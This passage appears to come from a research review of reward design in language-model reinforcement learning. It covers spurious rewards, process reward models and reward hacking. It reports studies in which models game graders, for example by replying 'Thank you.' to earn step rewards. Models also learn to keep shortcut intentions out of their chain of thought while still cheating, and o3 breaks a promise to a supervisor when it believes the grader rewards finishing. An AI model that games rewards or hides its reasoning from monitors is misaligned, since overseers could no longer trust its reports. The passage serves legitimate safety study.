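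Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show why clipping favours likely tokens. A token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before the average push turned downwards, which is impossible, so clipping can only raise it. If a token's old probability is 0.5, clipping pushes it back when it moves outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. The model therefore becomes more confident in whatever it was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though some runs still improved by chance.

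*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with the same model. In repeated runs, training without clipping often improved accuracy, while training with clipping could reduce it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and the paper calculated that an ordinary update was typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is not decisive, because random updates largely cancel over time while a small bias in one direction accumulates. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence that clipping isn't necessary.

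Chen and colleagues found that accuracy could improve whether entropy fell or rose. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers, and it fell with clipping and rose without it. Some researchers had suggested that training helps by lowering entropy, but a model can also become more confident in wrong answers, so lower entropy is not a sufficient explanation either.

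Their explanation is that random rewards harm strong models less. If n of G attempts at a problem are correct, correct labels would give those attempts a total advantage of n(1 − n/G), and random labels reduce that total by n(G − n)/G on average. With 16 attempts, the expected loss is 4 if half are correct and 3 if twelve are. The two formulas are equal, so random labels remove the entire advantage on average, however strong the model is. The calculation can explain why training disrupts strong models less, but not why they improve.

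Chen and colleagues' experiments show that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. A Llama model previously trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards, before training became unstable. It also improved with clipping.

### Memorised test questions

Another possibility is that the model had already memorised the test questions. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none of the questions word for word and answered only 2% correctly.

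Wu and colleagues then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have seen before. Correct rewards, graded by how close the answer was, steadily improved performance. Random rewards did not reliably improve it, and inverted rewards quickly ruined it. They concluded that spurious rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found signs of this inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. As the Qwen model was trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the answers to MATH-500 fell, while its perplexity on the full text of questions and answers rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They also identified units in the middle layers of the Qwen model that they could adjust to raise or lower its performance on the contaminated problems.

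Even so, memorisation doesn't account for every gain. Yan and colleagues saw a small improvement on LiveMathBench, and it came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that the model had learned to lay out its solutions better. Chen and colleagues' results with an improved Llama model don't rule out memorisation, because that model came from models that also showed signs of having seen MATH-500. But a weaker Qwen maths model, possibly with the same exposure, gained much less, which suggests that memorisation isn't enough without a certain level of ability.

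Some apparent gains come from a poor starting measurement. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, a standard layout for questions and replies, sharply lowered the accuracy of the untrained Qwen model. Much of the model's improvement during training only restored the accuracy it already had without the template. Shao and colleagues' follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% over the default prompt. A fair baseline therefore has to use the prompt that works best for the untrained model.

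### What the starting model can already reach

Random rewards can also help with problems the model could not have memorised. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used snapshots that OLMo-2's developers had released from throughout the model's training. They trained these on newly generated arithmetic problems, using either correct or random rewards.

An early snapshot of the model barely improved with either correct or random rewards. By the end of pre-training, the long first stage on mostly web text, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. The developers then switched to a more selective training mixture that included task-focused material. Shortly afterwards, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%. The later snapshot may have learned how to approach such problems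 without seeing the specific test problems.

Mao and colleagues trained the last two of these snapshots on the same attempts with the same random rewards, to separate the effect of the model from that of the quality of its attempts. Each row below summarises 16 runs.

| Snapshot that wrote the attempts | Snapshot in training | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
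| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later snapshot gained more from either set of attempts. Since the attempts and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the model being trained. This is a problem for Chen and colleagues' explanation, which depends on how many attempts are correct.

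The instruction in the prompt mattered as well. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the request to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the request too, accuracy always stayed between 14.5% and 23%. In some runs, a reminder of the kind of task seems to have been enough for training to strengthen useful habits.

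Mao and colleagues use the word "reachability" for how far a model can improve from its current state under a given kind of training. The term is useful for measurement but doesn't explain much by itself, because they define it by the size of the improvement. They acknowledge that the cause of the improvement could be as shallow as a better way of selecting words.

Random rewards are also much less dependable than their highest scores suggest. Across twelve snapshots from the later stage, their mean effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three. Picking the best run by its test score also uses the correct answers, which the rewards never did, so the average over all runs is the fairer measure.

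*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, calls the cause of the gains an open question because the main studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The evidence does rule out some simple answers. Clipping can't be necessary if models improve without it, and memorisation can't explain gains on newly generated problems. In the successful cases, the models all had some existing ability that training could bring out.

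Researchers can detect this kind of gain without knowing what causes it. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and comparing them with spurious rewards. For a process reward, researchers could train the same model on the same problems for the same amount of training, but with random step scores. If the random scores improve the model nearly as much, the improvement is weak evidence that the real scores are accurate.

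### Data that leave little room for bad behaviour

A learner can also behave well because its data contain few examples of bad behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner works from a fixed record of past attempts and can't try new actions. Its algorithm is usually pessimistic, meaning it assigns low values to actions whose consequences the record doesn't show.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents on such records. For many of the agents, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward quickly without falling. On several of this task's datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards did better than both the policy that had produced the data and agents trained to copy the data. Some also beat agents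 trained on the true reward.

Recordings stopped when the robot fell, so the longest recordings were mostly the best ones. A pessimistic learner tends to stay within what the recordings cover, and the only way to do that for long was to keep hopping. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

Suppose that rewards range from −1 to 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The worst possible return is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If the negated reward for hopping is −0.5 per step, hopping forever returns −50. The data doesn't show what happens after a fall, so a fully pessimistic learner assigns falling a value of −100 and stays upright. If it knew that a fall ended the attempt, it would prefer to fall at once and lose almost nothing. The researchers had removed the final transitions from the robot's data when they trained on wrong rewards.

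Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_c \le 0$$

Here r̃ is the possibly wrong reward, and the cost c is 1 for any combination of situation and action missing from the data and 0 otherwise. The constraint therefore requires the policy to use only combinations found in the data. If every policy that satisfies the constraint performs well under the true reward, r̃ hardly matters.

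The effect depends on the data and the algorithm. For a simulated running robot called halfcheetah, every recording lasted 1,000 steps, so a recording's length did not indicate its quality. Agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than agents that copied the data. The true reward also mattered more when the data came from many different policies, because agents could stay close to the recorded behaviour and still perform either well or badly. CQL, a popular algorithm, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a walking task.

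Li and colleagues measure this. They train on zero, random and negated rewards, evaluate the three results by the true reward, and divide the best achievable return by the difference between that return and the worst result. If the best return is 100 and the worst result is 80, the score is 100/20 = 5. If the worst result is 20, the score is 100/80 = 1.25. A high score means the data can produce good behaviour almost regardless of the reward, so success on those data is a poor test of the reward.

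The same problem could arise if a company tested a process reward on expert solutions and penalised the model for departing from them. The model might write sound steps by imitating the experts, even if the reward was wrong. Letting the model try its own solutions would be a harder test, because a badly designed reward could then lead it to take steps the experts never took.

### Proxies that agree with the goal only in training

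Sometimes the behaviour is good throughout training because two different goals require the same actions. If a reward for the intended goal and a reward for a proxy are equal in every training situation, they produce identical updates. No amount of training in those situations can determine which goal the learner will pursue elsewhere.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a platform game. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. The reward was correct, but during training an agent trying only to reach the end of the level would have earned it too.

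A judge that scores reasoning could also leave it unclear what a solver has learned. If tidy algebra is nearly always correct in the training problems, the solver may learn to write tidy algebra without learning to check it. To find out, a tester needs problems that contain tidy but incorrect algebra, such as a neat derivation with a false step.

In other cases the proxy and the goal already differ, but the learner isn't capable enough to exploit the difference. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated motorway where a learner controlled a car joining from a side road. The intended goal was a short average journey time, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller neural networks let the car join. Larger ones learned to stop it on the side road, which kept the other traffic moving fast but left the car stuck.

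An example with invented numbers shows how stopping can raise the reward even though the driver who stops never arrives. Suppose joining slows all 21 cars to 25 metres per second. If the joining car stops instead, the other 20 can drive at 30, and the average speed is 600/21, or about 28.6.

Pan and colleagues found several changes of this kind, in which a more capable learner earned more proxy reward while its performance on the true goal dropped sharply. Good results from a small model are therefore limited evidence about a larger one. A designer can look for such changes by training learners of increasing capability and measuring performance on the true goal separately from the reward.

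### How much good behaviour says about credit

Good behaviour after training is weak evidence of good credit unless the designer has ruled out these other explanations. How weak it is depends on how often the same behaviour would appear without good credit:

$$\frac{P(\text{good credit}\mid\text{gain})}{P(\text{bad credit}\mid\text{gain})} = \frac{P(\text{gain}\mid\text{good credit})}{P(\text{gain}\mid\text{bad credit})} \times \frac{P(\text{good credit})}{P(\text{bad credit})}$$

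Suppose a designer thinks good and bad credit are equally likely. If a model improves in 90% of runs with good credit and 80% with bad credit, seeing an improvement raises the probability of good credit only from 50% to 53%. If the model improves in just 10% of runs with bad credit, seeing an improvement raises that probability to 90%.

In experiments on language models, random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly three quarters of the gain on MATH-500 that correct rewards did. They gave OLMo-2, at the end of pre-training, only about a twentieth of the correct-reward gain on new arithmetic problems. A large gain in the second setting is therefore much better evidence that the reward contained useful information.

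A reward that beats random rewards can still be a proxy, however. A reward for reaching the end of a CoinRun level would beat them easily, and so would optimal advantages mistaken for rewards. Those errors show up when the tester changes the environment or uses the scores differently.

A reward can also carry useful information without crediting each step correctly. GRPO, for example, improves models while giving every step of an attempt the same credit. A designer could test whether the placement of step scores matters by shuffling them among the steps of each attempt, which keeps the total the same. If training works just as well after the shuffle, their placement contributed nothing.

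A lack of improvement can also mislead. Mao and colleagues' earliest snapshot gained an average of only 0.4 points from correct rewards because the model wasn't yet able to learn much from them.

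## What goes wrong when a model is trained strongly on step rewards?

A PRM can score existing solutions accurately and still make a bad reward, because training changes the solutions it has to score. Developers test a PRM on text that an earlier model wrote. A solver trained on the PRM's scores writes more of whatever scores highly, including anything the PRM overrates. Exploiting these errors is a form of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it.

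Suppose one attempt in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that gets the PRM's highest score however bad the maths is. If a developer uses the PRM only to pick the best of eight finished attempts, the chosen attempt will contain the phrase on fewer than one problem in 1,000. If the developer instead uses the PRM as a reward, and each round of training doubles the odds of the phrase, more than 60% of attempts will contain it after 14 rounds. The flaw would barely change the results of tests on ordinary solutions, since only 0.01% of them contain the phrase.

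DeepSeek tried PRMs and gave them up. In its paper on DeepSeek-R1, the company explains that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a given step is correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. The company also says that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek did find PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but thought the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

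### Why a sum of scores is easy to exploit

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the hacking to how step rewards are added up, rather than to errors in the PRM. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus all the later ones, so the total depends on the number of steps as well as their quality. Even with perfectly accurate correctness labels, this sum would reward a solver for restating the problem fifty times.

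The paper works through a real nine-step attempt that went wrong partway. The first three steps were planning and the other six were the solution. The table shows the credit that some of these steps receive under the usual sum and under Cheng and colleagues' alternative, which is based on the lowest score.

| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
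| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 7 (lowest score) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 9 (last step) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The PRM correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores here. But summing the scores gives large positive credit to the planning and negative credit to most of the solution, so solvers trained this way learned to write plans without ever solving anything.

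The proposed method, PURE (Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning), maximises the expected value of the lowest score in the attempt:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)\big]$$

Developers often rank finished solutions by their lowest step score, on the reasoning that one bad step is enough to ruin a solution, and PURE carries this rule over into training. If w is the step with the lowest score, the return from step t is

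$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares its score, and the steps after it get nothing. To fit this into existing software, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, and then sum as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the temperature T approaches 0, all the weight shifts to the worst step, and the sum becomes that step's score. The table uses T = 1, which gives a fairly rough approximation of the minimum, while the training runs used T = 0.1. Even at T = 1, the method makes every step of the failed attempt less likely and penalizes the first error most. It also removes the reward for padding, since fifty restatements with full marks don't change the lowest score.

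### What the minimum fixed, and what it didn't

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the human step labels in PRM800K. It slightly beat the previous best published score at finding the first error in a solution, so an unusually poor PRM can't explain the failures that followed. They then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The results below are averages over five maths benchmarks for solvers that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

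| Reward in training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.5 |
| Answer checks on every problem | 48.3 |
| Sum of PRM scores | about 30 |
| Minimum of PRM scores | 49.3 |
| Minimum of PRM scores, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

Training on the sum collapsed at step 25, and the figure of 30 comes from step 80. The other trained models' figures come from the best version saved during training, so the comparison favors them slightly, but the model trained on the sum still ended up worse than it began. Adding answer checks to the sum did not prevent the collapse. A solver trained on the minimum needed only about 30% as many training steps as one trained on answer checks to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

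The best result in the table beats answer checks alone by five points, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 questions. The combination also did best on average for the other two models, by smaller margins, so it probably has some real benefit.

Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Around step 270, the solver trained on PRM scores alone began to earn higher and higher scores while its answers rapidly got worse. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on the PRM. The solver had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Their PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't depend on whether anything follows. A polite remark is a harmless way to begin a solution, so it scored well even when the solution contained nothing else.

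Using the minimum may even encourage this, because an extra step can lower the lowest score but never raise it. If the attempt in the first table had stopped after its three planning steps, its lowest score would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70. This kind of reward removes any incentive to pad a solution, but it also creates a good incentive to leave out risky steps, including most of the maths.

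In another variant, the researchers compared each step's score with the average step score in the other attempts. This unintentionally penalised solutions with many steps, so the solver learned to write everything as one very long step. DeepSeek's complaint about defining a step applies here too, because a solver that controls where its steps begin and end can change its reward without changing its reasoning.

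Another failure also involved the answer checker. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, a solver started producing long, repetitive solutions that the checker still marked as right, and training collapsed within five updates. They tried withholding the reward from solutions that a simple test identified as repetitive, but the solver learned to repeat itself in ways the test missed.

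### Letting the answer checker decide first

Checking answers on a tenth of the problems kept PURE's training stable, which suggests giving the checker priority and using the PRM only where the checker is no help. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) builds a version of GRPO along these lines. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from the rewards when they are all equal. If a solver succeeds on 2% of attempts and makes eight at a time, all eight will fail about 85% of the time (0.98⁸). Every sampled attempt by a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters failed on 41.7% of MATH problems and on 79.2% of problems from DAPO-MATH, a harder collection.

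VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO whenever some attempts in a group succeed and others fail. When all of them fail, it uses PRM scores, and when all succeed it leaves the problem alone. For step j of attempt i, it adds up the scores from that step onwards and compares the total with the average over all steps in the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

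Here c̄ is the average and σ(c) the standard deviation. Trained on MATH, the method improved average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Agrawal and colleagues also report less reward hacking than with methods that turn the PRM's scores into a single reward for the whole attempt.

They give a mathematical reason for this. If the solver finds a style that raises all the totals in a group by the same amount, or multiplies them all by the same positive factor, the advantages don't change, so the solver gains nothing from the style.

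That argument doesn't cover padding, because longer attempts gain more than shorter ones. The formula also contains the kind of sum that PURE was designed to avoid. Suppose two failed attempts have three and eight steps, and every step scores 1. The totals run from 3 down to 1 and from 8 down to 1, with an average of about 3.8. The first step of the short attempt gets an advantage of −0.36 and the first step of the long one gets +1.83, although the PRM rated them equally. The long attempt's advantages also add up to more than the short one's.

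VeriGate limits the damage because the checker replaces the PRM on problems that the solver can sometimes solve, so the PRM can't directly reward padding there. On very hard collections, though, the PRM would supply most of the signal, and Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores were least reliable on those problems. It gave low scores to many correct solutions to DAPO-MATH problems.

### Correcting the credit afterwards

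A designer can also leave the rewards alone and change only the credit calculated from them. *C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching a document collection over several turns. Its detector flags invalid actions, such as a search command with a missing closing tag, and loops in which the agent repeats a search.

In one run, Jian and colleagues looked at 63,511 tokens in flagged passages and found that 29% had positive advantages, so training was making them more likely. They call this misguided reinforcement. Some of it is expected even when credit is right on average, because any estimate from a few attempts is noisy. A repeated search can also help if the agent overlooked something in the results the first time.

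An ordinary penalty for these passages would enter the return, and an algorithm with a critic could then spread it to innocent tokens nearby. C3 (Confidence-Guided Credit Correction) waits until the algorithm has calculated its advantages and changes only the positive ones in flagged passages:

$$\tilde A_i = -\kappa_i\, q_i\, A_i$$

The factor q is the severity of the problem, and κ is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens in the passage, so confident mistakes receive a stronger correction. A flagged token with an advantage of +0.5, a severity of 1 and a κ of 0.9 ends up with an advantage of −0.45. Negative advantages in flagged passages and all advantages outside them stay the same.

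Jian and colleagues tested C3 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven question-answering benchmarks. Adding C3 to PPO, an algorithm that uses a critic, raised average accuracy from 47.79% to 50.20%. Adding it to GDPO, a relative of GRPO, raised average accuracy from 48.37% to 49.23%. Two thirds of the PPO gain came from one benchmark, where C3 added 11.5 points. Plain PPO had made the model worse on that benchmark than it was before reinforcement learning, so much of C3's gain there made up for that loss. Using the same detector to supply ordinary rewards, for single turns or whole attempts, didn't consistently help.

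C3 never adds credit to a step for looking good, so an agent can't gain anything by producing more good-looking steps. It can still benefit from bad behaviour that the detector misses, such as rewording a repeated search. C3 also changes the goal. Suppose a flagged search makes no difference to success, and its estimated credit is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half. The average is 0 before the correction and about −0.48 after it, so the agent will learn to avoid the search, just as it would under a permanent penalty.

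### When the judge scores the model's own reasoning

Many language models write out a long stretch of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Unlike the lines of a proof, which are the product the user asked for, a chain of thought is mostly useful as evidence of how the model reached its answer. Rewarding it directly can change what the model writes without changing how it reaches its answer. Such rewards are still tempting, especially because models trained on outcomes alone sometimes win games while writing nonsense.

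In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one language model to read the reasoning of another as it worked on coding tasks. Monitoring the reasoning revealed reward hacking far more reliably than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and a weaker model could monitor a stronger one. The researchers then added the monitor's judgement to the reward. Light training with this reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with heavier training the agents learned to keep their intentions out of the reasoning and continued to cheat.

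Both results can come from the same reward. Suppose a shortcut raises a coding model's chance of passing its tests from 0.5 to 0.9, and a monitor subtracts 0.9 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. The last column below shows the push on each option, which is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Average reward | Push |
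|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.50 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.45 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.05 | 0.9 | +0.03 |

Honest work gains the most at first because it is common and silent shortcuts are rare. A developer who stopped training early would see a real improvement. But once training has removed the shortcuts that the model mentions, honest work earns less than the average reward, so it becomes rarer and silent shortcuts take over.

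Google has reported something similar from a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

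If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got slightly worse.

The word count was a fair measure of shortcuts at first because nothing had acted on the words separately from the behaviour, until the penalty did. A model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, but it would then lose some reward for passing the task. It could also leave out the words without losing any. Google's evidence that the penalty was responsible is a comparable run without it, in which talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. One pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, and Cheng notes that Gemini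 models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. That may make them quicker to learn to leave out the words.

*The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, draws a strict rule from Baker and colleagues' results that developers should never train on the signal they use to find out whether a model is misbehaving. Google's policy is close to this. According to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. It does use what they find to repair training tasks that can be cheated. These repairs remove the opportunity to cheat, so they put much less pressure on what the model writes than training against the monitors would.

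### Does training teach models to please the judge?

The solvers in PURE may have had no notion of a PRM, since a solver can produce "Thank you." by chance and repeat it because it is rewarded. A more worrying possibility is that a model learns that something is grading it, works out what the grader rewards and produces that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeker needn't cheat, and as long as the grader rewards what the user wants, it behaves the same as a model that aims to help the user. Similarly, when the coin is at the end of a CoinRun level, an agent heading for the end looks like one heading for the coin.

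To tell the two apart, the researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, according to which graders prefer one style of code and users or OpenAI's leaders prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. If f is a style, G the grader and D the other party, the measure is

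$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model uses f when it believes the grader likes f and the other party doesn't, and the second is how often it does so when the beliefs are reversed. A positive gap means the model favours the style it believes the grader likes. Both copies read about both styles equally often, so a gap can't come from familiarity alone. The researchers didn't just state the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might not believe them, or might recognise the test.

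They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap rose during the run, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. In an honesty test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to require it.

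| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty was being graded. An ordinary evaluation would therefore have scored it higher, even though its honesty depended much more on the grader. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains why this dependence is hard to train away. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader receives full reward, so training has nothing to correct. Punishing it for a broken promise may only teach it that this grader penalizes broken promises.

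Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained a model to cheat, and this model provided a useful check on the method. Its grader gap for one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained to cheat changed far less, which fits Redwood's view that it had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

The trend in o3 may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too light to produce it, or something about o3's training tasks may have caused it. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check the second explanation, because the o3 versions are not public.

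A model can also seek reward only in situations that look graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 paper in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the most easily cheated tasks they could find. This version cheated on other graded tasks but behaved like the ordinary model on requests unrelated to grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused.

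### How an unrewarded habit spreads

No designer rewards a model for thinking about its grader, so the habit has to spread by association. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits change under selection. In its simplest form, for small updates and a habit that is either present or absent, the change in how common the habit is depends on

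$$\text{Cov}(z,r) = f(1-f)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where z marks whether an attempt shows the habit, r is the reward, f is the fraction of attempts with the habit, and the bracket is the difference in average reward. If a fifth of attempts include speculation about the grader and earn 0.7 on average, against 0.5 for the rest, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. If only 1% do, it is 0.002, so the habit spreads slowly to begin with. If none do, nothing can spread. In a small simulation with GRPO, traits that were correlated with the reward but not part of it followed the predicted curves closely.

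Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a broader framework of this kind and tests it on language models. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A trick that works in one environment out of a hundred is reinforced in only 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of it. If this is right, training on more kinds of situation, the usual remedy for a bad proxy, could make reward-seeking worse.

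None of this requires step rewards. The documents that the o3 versions read were about the kind of automatic grader that checks finished work, and the equation is the same whether the model receives one reward or fifty. So replacing a PRM with an answer checker would not be enough to prevent reward-seeking.

A model that seeks reward can behave very differently under the two kinds of reward, though. If a checker rewards only the right number, the model usually has to find that number. With a PRM, it can earn reward by writing steps that score well even if they are wrong or useless, or if necessary steps are missing. A 50-step solution also gives the model 50 scores from the PRM, compared with one from the checker, so if the PRM scores some kinds of steps wrongly, the model can learn this faster. The difference between the two kinds of reward narrows when the outcome is itself a matter of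 judgement, as with an essay or medical advice, because a model can also learn what the judge of a finished essay rewards.

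## Can a process reward be legitimate because it ignores outcomes?

So far, human scores for steps have served as a substitute for credit, and often a poor one. Some AI safety researchers want such scores because they differ from credit. An AI system rewarded for results may learn to get them in ways that people would reject if they noticed. If it is rewarded only for steps that look sensible to a person beforehand, it gets no extra reward when an unnoticed trick later improves the result. On this view, a process reward should ignore outcomes, even if that makes it a less accurate measure of credit.

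### Two proposals under one name

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for process-based systems, in which people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part directly. In an outcome-based system, developers optimise everything together for the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare the process-based approach to engineering. Engineers had no record of near-identical telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

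Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. The person clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks whether each one reports a sound trial on similar people, and summarises those that pass. A developer could train a model on each of these small tasks without finding out whether the supplements helped. This would be especially useful for policy decisions and long-range forecasts, where the outcome arrives too late to train on. Stuhlmüller and Byun call the approach "safety by construction" because the system has no outcome measure to game. That safety requires each part to do little hidden computation, so that it has little room to do anything except its job.

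Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, used the name "process-based supervision" for a different proposal. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), reconstructed it after a long exchange of comments with him:

1. The AI thinks for a while without access to people or the live internet.
2. It proposes a step, such as sending a particular email.
3. For a small fraction of proposals, an auditor scores how good the step looks before anyone carries it out.
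4. The score adjusts only the thinking that the AI has done since its previous step.
5. Outside these audits, the AI or a person carries out the step, and the AI starts thinking again.

The AI might think for five hours in a way no human can follow. Ought's approach tries to limit such hidden computation, but Karnofsky's allows it. His version is safer because no training signal passes through real-world consequences. Suppose a sales agent sends a slightly misleading email and makes an extra sale. A reward for sales would reinforce the email, and over many rounds the emails could become more and more misleading. An auditor who scores only the draft never learns about the sale, so the sale can't reinforce anything.

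Byrnes agrees that this solves the problem of accidentally rewarding harmful behaviour a little at a time. It is not meant to stop an AI that behaves well throughout training and then suddenly acts against people.

Ought's version faces strong competition from outcome training. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that developers can almost always improve any single measure by training all the parts together on results, but the parts may then no longer do what their names suggest. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. A commenter on the post doubted that the people maintaining a process-based system would resist the pressure to train on results. DeepSeek's decision to drop PRMs gives some support to that doubt.

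### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

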